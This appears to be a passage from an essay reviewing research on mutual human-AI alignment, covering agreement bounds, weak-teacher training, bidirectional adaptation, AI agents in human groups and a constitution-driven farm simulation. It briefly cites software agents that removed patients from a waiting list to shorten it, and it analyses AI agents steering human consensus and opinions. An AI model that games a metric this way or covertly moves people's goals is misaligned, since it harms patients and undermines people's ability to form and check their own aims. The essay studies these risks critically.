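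An experiment with a known right answer can distinguish the two readings. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, 69 participants each sorted images into categories with a computer partner. The person saw each shape's brightness, angle and size, while the computer received its brightness and colour. The images came from three categories, which neither partner had enough information to recover alone. When the person proposed a name, one version of the computer accepted it with a probability that depended on the computer's own data. It always accepted a name that fitted those data better than the old one, and it accepted a name that fitted half as well half the time. Pairs with this version became significantly more accurate as they interacted, and did better than pairs whose computer always accepted or always refused.

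The people in those pairs did learn something. Each side's willingness to change its view depended on its evidence, whereas p and q in the hospital example do not depend on who is right.

### Alignment as agreement within a tolerance

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, defines alignment itself as a kind of agreement. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives the bounds below. The group has N agents, at least one of them human, and M tasks. Each task j has up to D possible states of the world and an objective fⱼ, which gives every state a value from 0 to 1. The agents start with different priors and different private information, and they tell one another what value they currently expect. They agree if, for every task j and every pair of agents i and k,

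Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ ) > 1 − δⱼ,

where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is the value that agent i expects after all the messages. The tolerance ε limits how far apart two agents may be, and δ limits how often they may exceed that distance. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, any two agents must be within 0.05 of each other more than 99% of the time.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

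M N² log(1/ε)

bits, however intelligent they are. Twice as many tasks need twice as much communication, and twice as many agents need four times as much. For a broad class of protocols, in which no single message changes beliefs too abruptly, the minimum rises to the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

In the other direction, fully rational agents can always agree after on the order of

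M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²)

messages. For one human, one AI and one task, this is about D + 1/(ε²δ²). The number of states can make even that impractical, since a task described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. Aumann's theorem assumes that the agents share a prior, and the first term is the cost of doing without that assumption. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who do share a prior can agree approximately after a number of messages that doesn't depend on D at all.

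The guarantee becomes exponentially worse for agents with limited computing power. In Nayebi's example, two agents with one task, a shared prior and very loose tolerances have an upper bound of about 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This bound applies to one procedure and shows how weak the guarantee is, not how long real agents would take. The lower bounds are firmer, but they describe the hardest cases. Nayebi concludes that people and AI systems should agree on a short list of objectives and concentrate on the states where mistakes would be dangerous.

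The criterion compares the agents' estimates only with each other, so agreement with a human doesn't guarantee that the AI is right about her goal. If f expresses what she wants and her estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, then an AI within 0.05 of her estimate is within 0.15 of the true value. But if her estimate is wrong by 0.6, the AI's may be too. And if f leaves out something she cares about, agreement about f won't reveal the omission. For example, the software agents that removed patients from a waiting list could meet the criterion perfectly if f measured only the length of the list.

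Nayebi presents an older framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a special case. In it, a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what she rewards. The robot is tied to the human's goal because the reward is hers by definition. The agreement criterion doesn't supply this tie, so whoever chooses f must supply it.

Approximate agreement can also hide disagreement about rare disasters. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth 0 instead of 1. This lowers its expected value by only a millionth, so two agents can agree within 0.01 even if one of them ignores the danger. Nayebi also proves that agents who learn one another's beliefs by sampling need on the order of a million samples to find a difference that small. He suggests studying agreement on specific measures of risk, which might require less communication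 than agreement on full expectations.

### Weak teachers and a strong student

If AI systems come to know more than their supervisors, people may have to guide systems whose work they can't fully judge. In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with small language models in place of human supervisors. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were the weak teachers, and a model with 70 billion was the strong student. The teachers first trained on answers that human annotators had preferred, then answered new questions, and the student trained on their answers.

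After this start, the student learned in each round from whichever teacher's answer it found least surprising, and each teacher learned from the student's answer. Training paired each of these answers with a bad one from a version of the learner trained on bad behaviour, then made the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

A separate model scored the student's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaged over three sets of questions, a student that only imitated the teachers scored 49.4, while the MACPO student scored 59.5 after one round, 67.4 after two and 67.9 after three. A student that rewarded its own answers peaked at 56.6 and then declined. Human judges also preferred the MACPO student's answers. On questions that tested helpfulness, they chose the MACPO student's answer 80% of the time and the self-rewarding student's 11% of the time.

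The teachers improved too, and the student did worse when Lyu and colleagues froze the teachers after the start. Diversity among the teachers also helped. With one teacher, the student got worse after the second round, but with three it was still improving in the third round.

These results are good evidence that models can improve by training on one another, because people and a separate model judged the outcome. The annotators' preferences also gave the group outside information from the beginning. The models that produced the bad answers never changed after their initial training, so each round still drew on those original labels. The method for choosing among teachers is a weak point, because an answer that the student finds unsurprising may be good or may contain a mistake that the student shares.

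In the comparison with human supervision, the teachers represent people, so training them on the student's answers corresponds to people coming to accept an AI's answers as examples of good behaviour. In the experiment, outside judges could confirm that the teachers' new standards were better. But if all human supervisors adapted in this way, nobody with the original standards would be left to judge the result, so some people would have to stay out of the exchange.

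### Adapting in both directions

*Bidirectional alignment* explicitly includes human adaptation. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, describe it as a process in which people and AI systems adapt to each other through interaction, evaluation and design. They want people to engage critically with AI systems as well as evolve alongside them. Their proposal is a research agenda and doesn't specify how much either side should adapt.

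In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) propose a method called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA) and test it on a navigation task. An AI moves through an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles but sees only the 3 × 3 area around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. Both adapt how they communicate. Reaching the goal square adds 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and each collision subtracts 5.

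BiCA also gives each side a budget for change. Training adds a penalty once a partner's behaviour has moved more than a set distance from where it started, measured by KL divergence. In the hospital example, a strict budget of 1 for the manager would stop her at 1, and the AI would come down to meet her. If the AI also had a budget of 6, it would stop at 4 and they would never agree. A budget limits how far a person can drift, but it limits useful learning by the same amount. If 8 were the right number of appointments, the manager would learn less with the budget than without it.

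Pairs trained with BiCA reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. But a neural network played the human in this task, with some built-in noise and a small chance of changing its habits after each message. The one-way version also lacked BiCA's learned messages, its mapping between the partners' internal representations and its instructor, so the gain may be due as much to better communication tools as to mutual adaptation.

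Li and Song also report that BiCA more than tripled the rate of mutual adaptation. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since the one-way version was designed to prevent the human side from adapting. The success rate is more informative because the goal square was fixed whatever the partners did, and they adapted only their signals and routes. The experiment therefore supports mutual adaptation in how partners pursue a goal, but it doesn't show whether letting them adapt the goal itself is safe.

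### People in groups with AI members

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (September 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues report an experiment on how real people adapt. They put people and language-model agents together in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the members met in random pairs and each described the same abstract shape, a tangram. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. There was no correct description, so the groups were forming a convention. The researchers measured the strength of consensus as the average similarity between the members' final descriptions.

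| AI members | Strength of consensus | Change from the all-human group | Who moved further toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | +8.0% | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | −23.1% | Humans |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | −14.5% | Humans |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4% | Humans |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, but agreement was harder when agents made up a third or half of the group. A large majority of agents restored agreement, but on a different kind of description. With three agents, the final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they listed parts, such as triangles and squares, and almost never compared the shape to anything in the real world. People in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three did. Someone who measured only the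 strength of consensus would have rated the two groups about equally.

A version of the two-party formula shows how a minority can steer a group. If members meet at random and each moves part of the way toward its partner, a member's influence is inversely proportional to how fast it moves. In a group with 16 humans, eight agents would hold two thirds of the total influence if each moved a quarter as fast as a human. The agents in the experiment started out closer to one another than the humans did, and changed less. But simple averaging can't explain why agreement weakened when agents made up a third or half of the group, since any group that averages this way would eventually converge.

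Chen and colleagues also report that when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the final words. This figure already adjusts for the number of agents, so it should be compared with 50%, not a third. It means each agent used those words about one and a half times as often as each human did in the rounds just after the words first appeared.

The designers of an AI system can change who adapts to whom. When Chen and colleagues told the agents in the one-third condition to adopt more of their partners' expressions, consensus didn't change significantly, but the agents' influence on the ideas in the final description fell by 43% relative to their influence on its wording. When the researchers told the agents to keep their own expressions, consensus weakened by about 10% and this relative influence more than doubled.

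At most proportions of agents, people were less willing to adopt an expression if they believed an AI had written it. In the group with 18 agents they were more willing, but that group had only six people. The analysis counts three agents at 12.5% and six humans at 75%, the same numbers as in a single group of 24, so some differences between proportions may be differences between particular groups. All the agents came from one model family, and consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.725 when a smaller model from that family replaced the usual one in the one-third condition. The proportions at which the pattern changes are therefore unlikely to hold for other systems.

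### Consensus as the goal

*Recursive alignment* removes the separate target. It defines an aligned agent as one that takes part in bringing everyone's goals into line with one another. The proposal starts from a real problem. If two rival powers each had a perfectly obedient AI, control would be solved, but the world could still end in war. An AI that sided with nobody and tried to reconcile the parties might do better.

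Its supporters also expect this kind of alignment to sustain itself. An agent that values the process would want to get better at it, and agents in a network would test one another, share information with those they trusted and withhold resources from those that stopped cooperating. If the network already held most of the power, even a selfish agent would benefit from cooperating. Supporters believe that many different starting points lead to this state, but that is a guess, and their argument doesn't explain how the network would first gain most of the power.

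Even if the network were stable, its agreements could be bad, and agents reviewing one another would miss any fault they all share.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, gives a related idea a more definite test, with agents that refuse to deal with those that break a norm. The work first appeared in July 2026, and the figures here come from the October revision. It simulates an economy of 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, makes each farm's decisions by following its *constitution*, a short list of written principles. Each round has the following steps:

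- Each farm chooses which of two seeds to plant.
- A barley farm and a hops farm read each other's constitutions and decide whether to trade. If both accept, they can make beer.
- Each farm decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in growth.
- Forty farms disappear. New ones go mostly to the farms that invested most, and inherit their constitutions.
- Every farm revises its constitution, and a quarter of them, on average, also have one principle rewritten from scratch.

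Because giving beer to humans slows a farm's growth, selection works against generosity. Chassang compared four starting constitutions, all of which told farms to return about half of their beer. *Altruists* traded with anyone. *Enforcers* refused partners that weren't committed to giving at least 40%. *Norm enforcers* also refused partners that lacked a rule about whom to trade with, "including a rule like this one". *Pragmatic norm enforcers* gave less when their partner was selfish, and relaxed their trading rules when the average share given to humans fell below 40%. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 rounds:

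| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the last 20 rounds, farms descended from altruists, enforcers and norm enforcers gave only about 6%. Pragmatic norm enforcers gave more throughout, though their share also fell. Norm enforcers delivered hardly more beer than ordinary enforcers, because they refused so many trades that total production dropped.

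Chassang's theory explains why simple enforcement breaks down. A farm that shares its beer but stops checking its partners loses nothing, because no one checks whether it checks them. As more farms stop checking, selfish ones can return. The self-referring rule prevents this because a farm that drops it loses its trading partners. Chassang proves that a large population of norm enforcers will expel rare deviants.

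The protection fails once deviants are common. Chassang's model with two types has norm enforcers and selfish farms, and each type can trade only with its own kind. If enforcers give away a fraction s of their beer, selfish farms grow faster once their share of the population exceeds (1 − s)/(2 − s). When s is a half, this threshold is one third, so norm enforcers need two thirds of the population to avoid losing share, and repeated mutations will eventually push them below that level. Pragmatic norm enforcers do better because they stop sacrificing growth when they are losing.

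The ranking in the simulation fits this theory, but the differences between the constitutions may also have other causes. The altruists' constitution mentioned giving to humans in one principle, the two plainer enforcement constitutions in two each, and the pragmatic one in three, and more mentions take longer to erase. The pragmatic farms also received the population's average share as extra information. All the trading rules require that farms can read one another's real constitutions, which Chassang recognises as a strong assumption.

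Chassang deliberately left human control out of the simulation, so people wrote the first constitutions and then had no further say. The simulation still has an outside measure of success, the amount of beer that reaches humans. This measure works because it assumes that humans want beer. If they came to want bread instead, the farms would get no signal of the change. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly defines alignment by AI systems' behaviour and its consequences for reproduction, without reference to their internal objectives. Such a definition can track whether the human population thrives, but not whether people get what they intended.

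### Correcting mistakes, changing one's mind, and speaking for many

The proposals differ most in what reaches the group from outside:

| Proposal | Who is in the group | Who moves | Signal from outside | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's framework | Humans and AI systems | Everyone | Private information about the world, and objectives fixed in advance | Estimates within ε, with probability above 1 − δ |
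| MACPO | Language models | Teachers and student | Human preferences at the start | Scores from a separate model and human judges |
| BiCA | An AI and a simulated human | Both, within budgets | Points for reaching a fixed goal | Reaching the goal, and measures of mutual adaptation |
| Recursive alignment | In principle, all agents | Everyone | None specified | Reconciled goals |
| Interactive Alignment | AI farms | Farms, through revision and selection | Human-written constitutions at the start | Beer given to humans |

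None of them includes an ongoing signal of whether human goals have changed, or whether a change was for the better. Supporters of mutual alignment can reply that one-way alignment has problems too, because people misjudge what will serve them and a system that only obeys will carry out their mistakes. The manager who holds back no appointments, for example, needs an AI that can persuade her to reconsider.

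This is the best reason for letting an AI influence people, but it holds only to the extent that the AI's errors differ from theirs. An AI that learned from human writing and approval may well share many human errors. If it also adapts quickly to the manager, it loses whatever independent judgement it had. It would be more useful if it explained why it favours 10 appointments before adjusting to her view, so that she could check how many emergencies the hospital receives. Correcting mistakes requires information to flow both ways, but it doesn't require the AI to have a goal of its own that influences hers.

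A defender might answer that people often can't state their goals until they see results. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes work by Shankar and colleagues on *criteria drift*, in which users' standards change as they see a model's outputs. The manager may find out what she wants only by reading several draft schedules, and an AI that kept following her first instructions would then serve a goal she no longer holds.

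But being led astray can feel like the same process. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) recommends value checks for humans as well as for autonomous agents. One such check would adapt Yang's test of varied starting points by randomly assigning similar managers to AIs that start from different positions. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, managers paired with an AI that starts at 10 end at 2, and those paired with an AI that starts at 20 end at 4, a sign that the AI's opinion has moved them. If both groups end near the same figure, the likelier cause is something they all saw, such as the draft schedules. The starting points have to differ by design, because two commercial models may lean the same way and produce a false match. Even if the groups match, the schedules themselves may have been misleading.

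People also disagree with each other, so one-way alignment requires deciding whose goals the AI should follow. When they disagree about values and no single answer is correct, the best available target may be a compromise that everyone helped to shape. Mutual alignment seems well suited to reaching such a compromise, and Nayebi's bounds suggest starting with a few objectives that most people can accept.

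But agreement among many people can also come from a common influence. Suppose 1,000 people with different goals each talk to the same AI. In each round, the AI moves toward their average goal, and each person moves 10% of the way toward the AI's position. After 20 rounds, the differences between the people are 12% of their original size, although they haven't spoken to one another and nobody has proposed a compromise. A survey would then show broad support for whatever the AI recommends.

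A supporter could accept this and require the compromise to come from a fair procedure, in which the people affected can speak, refuse and reopen the question. That would be an improvement, but it brings back a standard that doesn't depend on the group's agreement. Recursive alignment already includes such a standard, because its supporters rule out any arrangement in which one faction dominates the rest, even if that faction is a majority. An agreement reached under such domination would fail that standard even if every member, human and AI, had come to share the same goal.
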